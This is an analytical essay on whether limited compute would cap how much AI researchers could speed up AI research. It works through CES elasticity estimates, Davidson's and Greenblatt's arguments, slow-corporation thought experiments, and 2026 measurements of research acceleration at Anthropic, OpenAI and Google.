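Several researchers now think that progress on this question requires experiments inside AI companies. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying both labor and compute across teams, and note that varying the amount of AI labor would be cheaper than varying the number of people. The cheapest approach would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled.

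Answers to these survey questions would help estimate compute's share, but would provide little information about σ. The table shows the speedup from extra staff with the same compute, assuming equal shares.

| σ | Speedup with twice the staff | Speedup with ten times the staff | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 5.0 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | none |

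A manager would have to distinguish a 38% gain from a 41% gain to tell a ceiling of 5 from no ceiling. Asking about ten times the staff would separate the possibilities more clearly, but few managers have seen their staff grow tenfold without more compute. An experiment that gave some teams ten times as much AI labor could test for a ceiling directly, if the AI systems could do a researcher's work.

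## Is a low ceiling believable?

Estimates of σ from data allow anything from no speedup at all to an unlimited one. Davidson therefore also works backwards. He judges directly how fast research could go with unlimited labor and today's chips, and then finds the ρ that fits. Because the ceiling is s^(1/ρ), where s is compute's current share,

ρ = ln s / ln(ceiling)

With equal shares, a ceiling of 10 gives ρ = −0.693/2.303 = −0.30.

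In his Forethought note, Davidson calls a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 "kinda implausible". He bases this on conversations with AI researchers and on his list of ways abundant labor could speed up research. He concludes that ρ is above −0.3 and most likely above −0.2. He adds that a skeptic could accept a low maximum speed and argue for it, which he thinks is worth exploring.

The table shows the ρ that each ceiling implies.

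| Ceiling | ρ if s = 0.3 | ρ if s = 0.5 | ρ if s = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1.10 | −0.63 | −0.32 |
| 10 | −0.52 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| 30 | −0.35 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| 100 | −0.26 | −0.15 | −0.08 |

Davidson's two bounds come from the middle column. His claim that nearly all economic estimates of ρ imply an implausibly low ceiling also depends on s. If s is 0.3, even the manufacturing elasticity of 0.7 gives a ceiling of 17, which is above his threshold of 10. If s is 0.7, his own lower limit of ρ = −0.2 gives a ceiling of 6, which is below the threshold.

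One advantage of the method is that ρ depends on the logarithm of the ceiling, so people who disagree a lot about the ceiling can still make similar forecasts for a realistic amount of labor. With equal shares, ceilings of 10, 30 and 100 imply that 100 times today's labor would speed up research by factors of 4.8, 5.9 and 6.8. But the method can't test the ceiling, which is the guess Davidson started with.

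*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gives some evidence about the lowest ceilings. Jaffe and Sherburn gave AI models and human experts eight AI research problems, with up to 40 hours of computing on a single Nvidia H100 chip. The models and experts chose experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coding agent did all the programming. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human attempt with 2.3 times less computing time (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

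If better choices alone can more than double the speed of research on fixed hardware, a ceiling of 2 is hard to believe, at least for problems like these. But the confidence interval includes much smaller gains, and Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems for their quick feedback and easily checked results. Reaching an expert's result sooner is also easier than going far beyond it. Since December 2025, the best models' advantage in computing time has doubled about every three months, while their final scores relative to the experts have doubled only about every 15 months.

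### A forecast that starts from unlimited labor

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model that Lifland helped build, also takes a judgment about the ceiling as an input. The input is how fast research would go, relative to today, with infinite coding labor. The model's 90% interval for this speedup runs from 2.0 to 201, and its median ρ is −0.155.

Nobody can observe a laboratory with infinite labor, so the ceiling has to be estimated by judgment. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of its parameter values are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. For the part of the model that combines labor and compute, the guesses are answers to hypothetical questions about human researchers. These include how much research would speed up with infinite coding labor or with ten times more compute for experiments, and how much it would slow down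 with ten times less.

If ρ = −0.155, the formula s = ceiling^ρ gives s = 0.90 at the low end of the interval, a ceiling of 2.0, and s = 0.44 at the high end, a ceiling of 201. The middle of the interval on a logarithmic scale, about 20, gives s = 0.63. If s is 0.5 instead, the same interval corresponds to ρ between −1 and −0.13. That range includes both the strong complementarity that skeptics suggest and the weak complementarity that Davidson finds most likely.

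The values of s have a slightly different meaning here, because the model allows for diminishing returns to each input by raising labor to the power 0.5 and compute to the power 0.65 before combining them. These powers don't affect the ceiling, since the labor term still shrinks to zero, but they reduce the gain from extra compute. At s = 0.90, for example, 1% more compute raises research effort by 0.58% instead of 0.90%.

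The ceiling of 2.0 to 201 covers only coding labor. The model treats skill at choosing and interpreting experiments as a separate multiplier, so unlimited researchers who were also better at these tasks could go faster. Davidson's ceiling already includes such researchers, so his 10 and 30 aren't directly comparable with this interval. Lifland also points out that a project with vast amounts of labor could move to research that needs less compute. The model leaves this out, which is one of his reasons for expecting faster progress after automation than the model predicts.

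### Guesses about a large but finite workforce

It may be easier to judge what a particular number of AI researchers could do. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden imagine that a company replaces every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. This raises cognitive labor 900-fold while compute stays fixed. They assume software progress would then be 2 to 32 times as fast as it was from 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8.

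This range is for a finite amount of labor, so its upper end of 32 is not a ceiling, although it happens to equal the ceiling in Davidson's earlier example. The model that uses the range is Cobb-Douglas, which has no ceiling.

Davidson and Houlden looked at several kinds of evidence, which the table summarizes.

| Method | Speedup of software progress |
|---|---|
| Asking five AI researchers for the total speedup | 10 |
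| Asking them about each source of speedup separately | 28 |
| Asking researchers how much a loss of compute would slow them down | 21 |
| Adding up specific improvements | 5 for AI that matches top human coders, 417 for AI that matches top researchers |
| Calculating with a Cobb-Douglas function | 15 |

The five researchers estimated the speedup in overall AI progress, and Forethought doubled their answers because it attributes half of recent progress to software. Before doubling, their average answer was 5 when they gave a single number and almost three times as high, 14, when they considered each source separately. This sensitivity to the form of the question suggests that their direct judgments about a ceiling would be no more stable.

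The median of 8 is lower than nearly every number in the table. Davidson and Houlden chose a cautious value because weaker AI systems would probably make many of the easiest improvements before full automation arrived.

A guess about the speedup from a finite amount of labor implies a ceiling only with further assumptions. In their Cobb-Douglas calculation, Davidson and Houlden count 30 parallel copies as 30^0.6 ≈ 7.7 times the labor, because parallel researchers partly duplicate each other's work. They count the copies' 30-fold speed in full, so labor rises about 231-fold. With equal shares, a speedup of 8 from that much labor corresponds to ρ = −0.18 and a ceiling of 47. If every copy also counted in full, labor would rise 900-fold, and the same speedup would correspond to ρ = −0.26 and a ceiling of 15.

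The top of their range, however, is a speedup of 32. With 231 times the labor and equal shares, Cobb-Douglas gives a speedup of 15, and complements give less. So 32 is possible with complements only if s is below 0.36.

The answers about losing compute also suggest a low s. In interviews for AI 2027, a 2025 forecast by Kokotajlo, Lifland and others, researchers thought that having ten times less compute would slow their progress by 40%. With equal shares, the slowdown would be 68% under Cobb-Douglas, and larger if compute and labor are complements. At ρ = −0.2, a 40% slowdown corresponds to s = 0.18 and a ceiling of about 4,800. For the same slowdown to fit a ceiling of only 20, s would have to be 0.10 and ρ would have to be −0.78.

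Such a low s contradicts most evidence from laboratories' spending. The researchers may have imagined losing their own compute while their colleagues kept theirs. In that case, they could still learn from their colleagues' experiments, so their answers would understate how much losing compute would slow a whole company.

### The slow corporation

Most people find it easier to imagine a shortage of labor than a huge surplus, so Greenblatt and Lifland (2025) compare three imaginary companies in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*.

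| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | All like the median employee of a leading AI company | Like today's leading companies after rapid hiring | All like the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing (H100-years) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

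AutomatedCorp represents a company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they experience a calendar year as 50 years. SlowCorp's employees are 50 times slower than NormalCorp's. The number of chips varies so that all three companies can do the same total amount of computing. The comparison leaves out practical problems such as splitting a training run across 500 million chips.

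Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's week of progress. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large, so they expect a speedup of at least 10, with a best guess of 20. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be far slower than NormalCorp, but AutomatedCorp only a little faster, has to explain why extra labor stops helping at around today's level.

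The CES function provides such an explanation. Greenblatt and Lifland chose the numbers of employees to allow for duplicated work. At SlowCorp's size, five times as many people count as about 3 times the labor, and at NormalCorp's size it takes 50 times as many people to get the same increase. Combined with the 50-fold difference in speed, this changes labor by a factor of about 160 in each direction from NormalCorp, ignoring differences in labor quality.

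With equal shares and fixed compute, the slowdown from dividing labor by 160 is 160 divided by the speedup from multiplying labor by 160, whatever the value of ρ. Dividing labor by 160 has the same effect as multiplying compute by 160 and then dividing both inputs by 160. Because the shares are equal, the first step gives the same speedup as multiplying labor by 160. The second step divides research effort by 160.

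| ρ | Slowdown with 1/160 of the labor | Speedup with 160 times the labor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.6 | 12.6 | none |
| −0.1 | 17 | 9.2 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 23 | 6.8 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 39 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 81 | 2.0 | 2 |

The slowdown and the speedup are equal only in the Cobb-Douglas case. When labor and compute are complements, a worse slowdown at SlowCorp goes with a smaller speedup at AutomatedCorp. Within the CES function, a strong feeling that SlowCorp would be hopeless is therefore a reason to expect a low ceiling.

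Greenblatt and Lifland illustrate this objection with wheat. A farm with 100 times less water grows much less wheat, but 100 times more water hardly helps. They doubt that the same is true of AI research, because its compute has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since 2012 without labor becoming a hard bottleneck. The assumption that the two steps are similar therefore depends on this historical argument.

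They also mention reasons SlowCorp might do especially badly. People lose time starting a project and switching between tasks, so a week may be worth less than a fiftieth of a year. SlowCorp also loses its best researchers, whereas AutomatedCorp mostly improves its average ones, and that improvement may matter less than the loss.

A commenter added that today's methods suit today's ratio of labor to compute. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher, and its employees wouldn't know what to do with them. A company that had always had this ratio would have automated more of its experiments and designed training runs that finish in a day. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but the commenter had no intuition about how much slower. This objection weakens the case for a speedup of 10 but doesn't support any particular lower number.

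Another commenter thought 10 more likely than 20, since 1,000 research groups working in parallel might find the same 20 insights 50 times. Greenblatt replied that even with a harsh penalty for parallel work, 50 times as many researchers would help about as much as a fivefold increase in speed. AutomatedCorp's researchers also think 50 times as fast, and the penalty doesn't apply to that speed.

### What the growth of compute implies

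Greenblatt developed the historical argument in the comments on Davidson's Forethought note. He imagined Bob, the lone slow researcher, and also a world where AI companies have today's employees but their only computer is a man with an abacus. People in that world could use ρ = −0.4 to argue that modern chips, about 10^16 times as fast as the abacus user, would speed up research only about fourfold.

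Davidson answered, as with Bob, that the calculation doesn't apply where one input is already a hard bottleneck, and that neither input is one today. In the abacus world, another researcher would add almost nothing because they would have no computing to use. Compute's share would be close to 1, and the correct formula would predict an enormous gain from better computers.

This reply deals with the imaginary worlds, but the actual history is harder to explain. Greenblatt estimates that compute for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude in the 13 years after AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. The number of people working on frontier AI research grew by three or perhaps four orders of magnitude. After adjusting for quality and for the difficulty of working in parallel, he thinks labor grew by only about two orders of magnitude.

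Even a small part of this growth should have made labor very scarce if ρ were −0.4. Suppose a laboratory starts with equal shares, and its compute rises 100-fold while its labor stays the same. The compute term falls to 100^−0.4 = 0.158, and the labor term stays at 1. Compute's share is then

s = 0.158 / (0.158 + 1) = 0.137

Unlimited labor could still speed up research by a factor of 0.137^(−2.5) ≈ 144, according to the formula for the remaining speedup. Adding 1% more labor would raise research effort by 0.86%, while adding 1% more compute would raise it by only 0.14%. A lab that divided its budget well would spend about six times as much on staff as on research compute.

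Real laboratories appear to spend at least as much on research compute as on staff. Greenblatt says a CES function with low substitution predicts that companies would spend a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as chips got cheaper, and he considers that prediction very false. He also thinks more researchers would have sped up progress considerably three or four years earlier, when laboratories had 100 times less compute. If so, the compute added since then should allow labor alone to speed up progress by a factor of more than 100.

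A defender of a low ceiling could reply that compute was extremely scarce in 2012 and that its growth has only now brought it into balance with labor. Suppose s is 0.5 today and compute has grown 10,000 times as much as labor since 2012. The 10,000 figure uses the larger of Greenblatt's estimates of labor growth, which is the most favorable case for the defender. The table shows what these assumptions imply for 2012.

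| ρ | Compute's share in 2012 | Ceiling in 2012 | Ceiling today |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.98 | 1.06 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.86 | 2.1 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.72 | 28 | 1,024 |

At ρ = −0.4, unlimited researchers in 2012 could have made research only 6% faster with the chips of the time. Greenblatt doubts this, with good reason. Some later inventions, such as batch normalization, which makes training more stable, could have run on 2012 hardware, and more researchers might have found them sooner. At ρ = −0.2, unlimited researchers could have roughly doubled the pace, which also seems low. If ρ stayed constant and raw compute is the right input, this history is evidence that ρ is closer to zero than Davidson's lower limit.

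Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from the fall in the price of compute relative to wages. That fall explains why companies bought more compute per employee. But if compute and labor were complements, it should also have reduced compute's share of their budgets, and that share didn't fall.

Other commenters' suggestions would change how the inputs are counted. Better tools may have made each researcher more productive, so that effective labor grew faster than headcount. But to close the gap completely, each researcher would have to be 10,000 times as productive as in 2012. Extra compute may also have strongly diminishing returns. With the exponents in the AI Futures Model, eight orders of magnitude of compute count as 5.2 and four of labor count as 2, which still leaves a gap of more than 1,000-fold.

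Davidson found the argument fairly convincing against the simple version of his model, which uses raw compute as the input. It made him more confident that ρ in that version is above −0.2.

### If near-frontier experiments are the scarce input

He thought a version with near-frontier experiments could survive the objection. He guessed that the number of these experiments a laboratory can run has fallen a little over the past decade, because the largest training runs have grown along with total compute. Labor has meanwhile grown perhaps 100-fold, or tenfold after adjusting for quality and duplicated work.

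In this version, labor is now the more abundant input. Starting from equal shares with ρ = −0.4, a tenfold rise in labor raises s to 0.72 and limits the remaining speedup to 2.3 times. Davidson thought this looked roughly realistic, since laboratories want more compute but still benefit from more researchers. It would also explain why they spend ever more on compute, since they need more just to keep running the same number of near-frontier experiments. The history that counts against a low ceiling for raw compute is therefore compatible with a very low ceiling in this version.

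A commenter questioned whether the number of experiments at each company has fallen. If OpenAI now spends $100 million on training a model instead of $1 million, it could still spend another $50 million on 500 experiments, each a thousandth of that size. Davidson still thought the number had fallen, though he wasn't confident. He believed that OpenAI's largest runs used far less than 10% of its compute in 2015, and that this was no longer true by 2025.

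The main disagreement is about how much researchers can learn from smaller runs. In the discussion of the slow corporations, Greenblatt suggested that AutomatedCorp could aim for smaller models. It might choose a final training run of 10^25 operations, about 1,000 times smaller than its compute would allow, and then run many experiments near that size. He estimated that this would set the company back by a little over four years' worth of algorithmic progress. At 20 times today's pace, the company could make that up in about ten or eleven weeks, if its methods kept improving at the smaller scale.

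A commenter in the same discussion objected that some methods show no benefit in small models. Researchers might never have discovered tool use, step-by-step reasoning or training with human feedback by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, because such models were too weak to benefit. Another commenter guessed, without inside knowledge, that developers usually test new training methods with at least 1% of the final run's compute.

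Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* supports this concern. Much of the measured improvement in efficiency might come from a few "scale-dependent" changes, which help more in larger training runs. Researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* were also uncertain how far many small experiments could replace large ones.

Greenblatt answered that if lessons from small models never carried over, past algorithmic progress would be useless for much larger future models. Yet laboratories still use older inventions such as the transformer, the network design behind most language models. The other commenter agreed that gains accumulate, but thought that each new one needs more resources. Both can be right if some improvements need large experiments and others don't. A laboratory with unlimited labor would then concentrate on the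 ones that don't. Overall progress would have a low ceiling only if the improvements that need large experiments were indispensable.

Greenblatt's last argument applies however one counts experiments. He imagined a company with OpenAI's resources, staffed by aliens who think ten times more slowly than people and whose best researcher is only about as good as OpenAI's median one. He guessed that this company might progress ten times more slowly than OpenAI. By symmetry, a company whose employees think ten times faster than OpenAI's and are all as good as OpenAI's best researcher should progress perhaps ten times faster or more. It would be surprising if the benefits of better labor stopped at exactly the level of OpenAI's staff.

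Davidson replied that this coincidence, however odd, can be checked. If near-frontier experiments were the bottleneck, the aliens would have spare compute, because they couldn't write code for experiments fast enough to use it all. They wouldn't ask for more chips, whereas human researchers do. So human researchers could be near the point where more labor stops helping, even though the aliens are far from it.

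He then pointed out, against his own reply, that the aliens probably would benefit from more compute, because they could search automatically through many model designs or run every experiment at full scale. Evolution produced intelligence through enormous trial and error with almost no thought. He called the aliens probably the strongest argument against the near-frontier version, but not a devastating one, because defenders of that version can insist that extra compute would be useless to the aliens.

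The CES function doesn't require anything so extreme. If the aliens supply a tenth of OpenAI's labor, and labor and compute have equal shares at OpenAI, s for the aliens is 0.28 at ρ = −0.4 and 0.09 at ρ = −1, so they would still want more chips, though less than OpenAI does. At ρ = −0.4, their company would be only about four times slower. For it to be ten times slower, their labor would have to be worth about 1/32 of OpenAI's, and multiplying OpenAI's labor by 32 would make its research only 3.2 times as fast. So the alien example is a problem mainly for people who share Greenblatt's intuition that the steps up and down are similar.

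Greenblatt saw one other way to defend a ceiling of about 10, which is to assume that more compute always speeds up research, while labor can multiply the pace by only a limited factor, however much compute there is. This would avoid the problem with history, because growing compute would never make labor the bottleneck. But it would also mean that if compute and labor grew together, additional labor would eventually become worthless, which Greenblatt found strange. Davidson found this less strange, because researchers might learn nothing about much larger models from very small experiments, and there may be a limit to how well anyone can design an experiment. But he thought these limits were unlikely to matter before research was ten times as fast.

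Davidson also considered a limit on how many experiments researchers can run one after another, which resembles the limit on parallel work that Trammell proposed at Epoch AI. He doubted that this would prevent a tenfold speedup. The function he tried needed a carefully chosen constant to make today's researchers far better than the slow aliens but superintelligent ones only slightly better than today's. It would also imply that expanding research in other sciences becomes pointless beyond a certain size, which he said had never happened.

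## How soon would the ceiling show in measured speedups?

Guesses about hypothetical companies put the ceiling anywhere from about a 2-fold speedup to a several-hundred-fold one. AI companies now use AI systems in their own research, so measured speedups might narrow this range. Whether they do depends on how much labor it takes to get near the ceiling.

Suppose compute stays fixed and research effort reaches a fraction f of the ceiling. Setting Y = f × s^(1/ρ) in the CES formula and solving for labor gives

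L = [s(f^ρ − 1)/(1−s)]^(1/ρ)

At half the ceiling, f^ρ is 2^|ρ|. With equal shares (s = 0.5), the formula becomes L = (2^|ρ| − 1)^(−1/|ρ|). At ρ = −0.4, 2^0.4 − 1 is 0.32, and 0.32^(−2.5) is about 17. A laboratory would need about 17 times today's labor to reach half of its 5.7-fold speedup ceiling.

| ρ | Ceiling | Labor for half the ceiling | Labor for 90% of the ceiling | Gain from doubling labor at half the ceiling |
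|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 33% |
| −0.4 | 5.7 | 17 | 2,600 | 16% |
| −0.2 | 32 | 14,000 | 230 million | 9% |
| −0.1 | 1,024 | 3 × 10^11 | 6 × 10^19 | 5% |

At ρ = −1, research already runs at half its ceiling speed today. At ρ = −0.2, the company Davidson and Houlden imagined, with 900 times today's labor, would reach a speedup of only about 10, a third of the ceiling. Reaching half the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 would take about 200 times today's labor if compute's share, s, is 0.7, and about 950,000 times if s is 0.3.

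Real companies also keep buying chips. Doubling both labor and compute doubles research effort, so the labor figures in the table then apply to labor's growth relative to compute. If labor grew tenfold a year while compute tripled, a laboratory with equal shares would reach half its ceiling after 2.4 years at ρ = −0.4, 8 years at ρ = −0.2 and 22 years at ρ = −0.1. If labor and compute both tripled each year, the laboratory would get no closer to its ceiling.

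### Do −0.2 and zero differ in the early stages?

In his Forethought note, Davidson wrote that the choice between ρ = −0.2 and ρ = 0 makes little difference while total cognitive labor is 10 to 1,000 times the human contribution. He thought it would matter a lot from about 100,000 times. The table tests this with equal shares and fixed compute, and converts each speedup into the time a laboratory would need to do research that takes a year at today's pace.

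| Cognitive labor (today = 1) | Speedup at ρ = −0.2 | Speedup under Cobb-Douglas | Time for a year's research at ρ = −0.2 | Time under Cobb-Douglas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 132 days | 115 days |
| 100 | 6 | 10 | 61 days | 37 days |
| 1,000 | 10 | 32 | 35 days | 12 days |
| 100,000 | 20 | 316 | 18 days | 1.2 days |

Davidson is right that the difference from Cobb-Douglas is small for a tenfold increase in labor, where the gap is 12%. The difference is hard to call small for larger increases, since research is 40% slower than under Cobb-Douglas with 100 times the labor and three times slower with 1,000 times.

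Davidson's broader point still holds, because he wanted to know whether compute would stop an acceleration from starting, and a tenfold speedup would be dramatic with or without a ceiling. But someone planning how to respond would care whether a year's research took 12 days or 35. The claim also depends on his range for ρ. At ρ = −0.4, 100 times the labor gives a speedup of only 3.9, and he accepts that compute could start to limit progress sooner if ρ is below −0.2.

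### Why a small speedup says little about the ceiling

Today's increases in labor are much smaller than 100-fold. The next table compares 3.5 times the labor, roughly what Kwa thinks would double the pace of research, with 30 times the labor.

| ρ | Ceiling | Speedup with 3.5 times the labor | Speedup with 30 times the labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1.87 | 5.5 |
| −0.2 | 32 | 1.80 | 4.1 |
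| −0.4 | 5.7 | 1.73 | 3.2 |
| −1 | 2 | 1.56 | 1.9 |

With 3.5 times the labor, research with no ceiling is only 4% faster than research with a ceiling of 32. Suppose a company could score its teams' output, and the scores of otherwise identical teams had a standard deviation of about 50%. Even if the company knew s exactly, it would need about 1,300 teams with normal labor and 1,300 with 3.5 times as much to separate the two cases by two standard errors. With 100 times the labor, eight teams of each kind would be enough.

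The company wouldn't know s exactly, which makes the problem harder. If it measured a speedup of 1.80 from 3.5 times the labor, all of the following combinations would fit that result.

| ρ | Compute's share s | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | none |
| −0.2 | 0.50 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.47 | 6.7 |
| −1 | 0.38 | 2.6 |

Economists call this an identification problem, because more than one set of parameters explains the same data. A small error in measuring labor makes the parameters just as hard to identify. If labor had really risen 3.24-fold, Cobb-Douglas with equal shares would also give 1.80.

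An observed speedup still sets a limit on ρ. If a laboratory speeds up research by a factor of S without adding compute, its ceiling must be higher than S:

S < s^(−1/|ρ|), and therefore |ρ| < ln(1/s) / ln S

This is Davidson's backward calculation, but it uses a measurement instead of a guess, and it doesn't require knowing how much labor rose. With equal shares, a speedup of 2 means that ρ is above −1, a speedup of 5 that it is above −0.43, and a speedup of 10 that it is above −0.30. To show that ρ is above −0.2, the laboratory would have to reach a speedup of 32, or more if s is below 0.5.

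A large speedup can rule out a low ceiling, but a small speedup can't establish that a ceiling exists, because labor may not have grown much. Establishing that would require labor to keep rising relative to compute while research effort hardly changed.

### From lines of code to research speed

Anthropic's figure of eight times as much merged code per contributor is one of the few measurements anyone has converted into a research speedup. Kwa first treats a researcher's output as a Cobb-Douglas combination of coding and other work, with time split equally between the two before AI. Eight times the code gives 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83 times the output.

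The elasticity of substitution between coding and other work barely affects this estimate. If the two are complements, researchers must have moved time away from coding, so each remaining hour of coding must have produced more than eight times as much code, but the additional code is worth less. These two effects almost cancel when code output rises by a factor of about 7.4. METR's interactive chart *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* shows that the estimate stays within 3% of 2.83 for elasticities from 0.5 to 2.

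The quality of the code matters more. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines of code per task when they could use AI. Kwa takes 1.83 as a "sketchy" central figure, which reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold. If AI also speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, researchers' output rose only 1.84 to 2.08 times. But if AI makes the rest of their work 1.3 times as fast, the original estimate rises to 3.22. Kwa's own central estimate, which counts only coding agents, is about 2.5. Others at METR disagree with the analysis.

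To convert the increase in researchers' output into a research speedup, Kwa applies Greenblatt's exponents of 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for compute. With compute unchanged, a 2.83-fold increase gives a speedup of 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. This number can't be used as evidence against a ceiling, because Kwa calculated it with a Cobb-Douglas function, which has none. With the same labor and s = 0.45, the speedup would be 1.72 at ρ = −0.2 (ceiling 54), 1.68 at ρ = −0.4 (ceiling 7.4) and 1.55 at ρ = −1 (ceiling 2.2). Uncertainty about labor has a larger effect than any of these changes in ρ. Under Cobb-Douglas, a 1.84-fold increase in researchers' output gives a speedup of 1.40, while a 3.22-fold increase gives 1.90.

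### What Anthropic's progress shows

Anthropic has tried to judge the overall pace directly. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview described the acceleration due to AI as "well short of" a sustained doubling, and as coming mostly from engineering rather than research judgment. Kwa doesn't see this as a contradiction. Research also needs compute, so researchers could be more than twice as productive while research as a whole was less than twice as fast.

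Later evidence puts the figure closer to a doubling. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), METR published an outside assessment of Anthropic on November 5. METR found that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the change. The assessment wasn't a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

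If the whole 1.9× speedup came from AI labor with no additional compute, and shares were equal at the start, then |ρ| would be below 1.08 and σ above 0.48. This would count against the Leontief case, unless the laboratory started with idle chips, but a ceiling of 2 would still be possible. The low end of the confidence interval would allow |ρ| to be as high as 1.7, while the high end would require it to be below 0.67, which would put the ceiling above 2.8.

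The assumption about compute is doubtful, though. Compute has been growing, and a new training method can also raise benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. In a separate Epoch AI comparison starting in September 2024, the best score rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 among models without reasoning. Changing the kind of model can evidently double the measured pace without automated researchers.

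METR's comparison period began in March 2024, so its baseline already includes most of that acceleration. But a similar acceleration could have happened since. dprkay (2026) replotted METR's data in *dprkay's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong and found that a one-time jump with the Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits quite well. METR had argued against a jump alone, but not against this combination. If the faster growth reflected AI labor but the jump did not, the limit on |ρ| would loosen to 1.4.

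Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, highlights another of METR's conclusions, that it saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors.) This is weaker evidence against a low ceiling than it sounds. After a speedup of S, compute's share has risen from s to s × S^|ρ|. If the shares start equal and ρ = −0.2, a speedup of 2 raises compute's share to 0.57. A further 10% of labor would then raise research effort by 4.1%, compared with 4.9% under Cobb-Douglas. Nobody at the company would notice that difference, even though there is a ceiling.

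### How much labor do AI agents add?

OpenAI published a more detailed account of its own research on November 18, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. According to The Rundown AI, the company estimated that agents completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers also changed what they delegated, so part of the improvement may come from choosing more suitable tasks.

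The agents' abilities were uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). OpenAI had warned in September that the work agents do worst would take up more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck, and that compute might matter more as other bottlenecks shrank. A negative ρ predicts that compute's share will rise, but so far the rise has only been forecast, not measured.

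It is hard to tell from OpenAI's figures how much labor has grown. In October, agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. If an agent's workday were worth a person's, labor would be 6.7 times what it was without agents. But in a company survey of 101 people, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team for three months of access to frontier agents. If that is the most they would give up, and the team would shrink only for those three months, agents make each remaining person about 1.7 times as productive.

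With equal shares for labor and compute, these two figures imply speedups of 2.6 and 1.3 under Cobb-Douglas, which has no ceiling. With 6.7 times the labor and ρ = −1, which sets a ceiling of 2, the speedup would be 1.7. So the speedup depends more on which of the two ways of counting labor is used than on whether there is a ceiling of 2 or none.

A METR survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026 found a similar spread. The median estimate of AI's effect was 3x for speed but between 1.4x and 2x for the value of their work, depending on how the question was worded. The speed figure may exaggerate the benefit because people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. METR also distrusts both sets of answers, because participants in its 2025 study overestimated AI's effect on their speed by 40 percentage points.

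Counting experiments instead of hours doesn't solve the problem. OpenAI reported in September that experiments per active researcher had reached a record in August, but also that its compute had grown significantly since 2025. In November, LessWrong user Grendel1209 (2026, *Grendel1209's Shortform*) pointed out that in the newer charts, code per contributor had risen about eightfold while experiments per researcher had nearly leveled off. Grendel1209 considered this evidence against METR's finding of an almost twofold speedup at Anthropic.

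A flat number of experiments per researcher is weak evidence of a ceiling, because a laboratory with fixed compute can learn more from the same number of experiments by choosing them better. The charts do suggest that much of the additional code went into something other than running more experiments.

Google reported the smallest effect. Its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of it. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The October finding deserves more weight because it came from a formal assessment rather than an interview. However, it gives no information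 about the ceiling, because as S approaches 1, ln S approaches zero and the limit on |ρ| disappears.

### An experiment that could find a ceiling

The ratio of labor to compute is what matters in the CES function, and an experimenter can raise it by taking compute away. This is cheaper than adding labor, and it is also more revealing if the ceiling is low. The table shows how much labor a team with equal shares would need to maintain its initial research effort with less compute.

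| Compute (normal = 1) | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 2.2 | 2.6 | no amount is enough |
| 1/4 | 4 | 6.9 | 29 | no amount is enough |
| 1/10 | 10 | 81 | no amount is enough | no amount is enough |
| 1/20 | 20 | 5,400 | no amount is enough | no amount is enough |

A team whose compute fell to a quarter and whose labor grew tenfold would do more research than before if ρ were −0.2, and less if ρ were −0.4.

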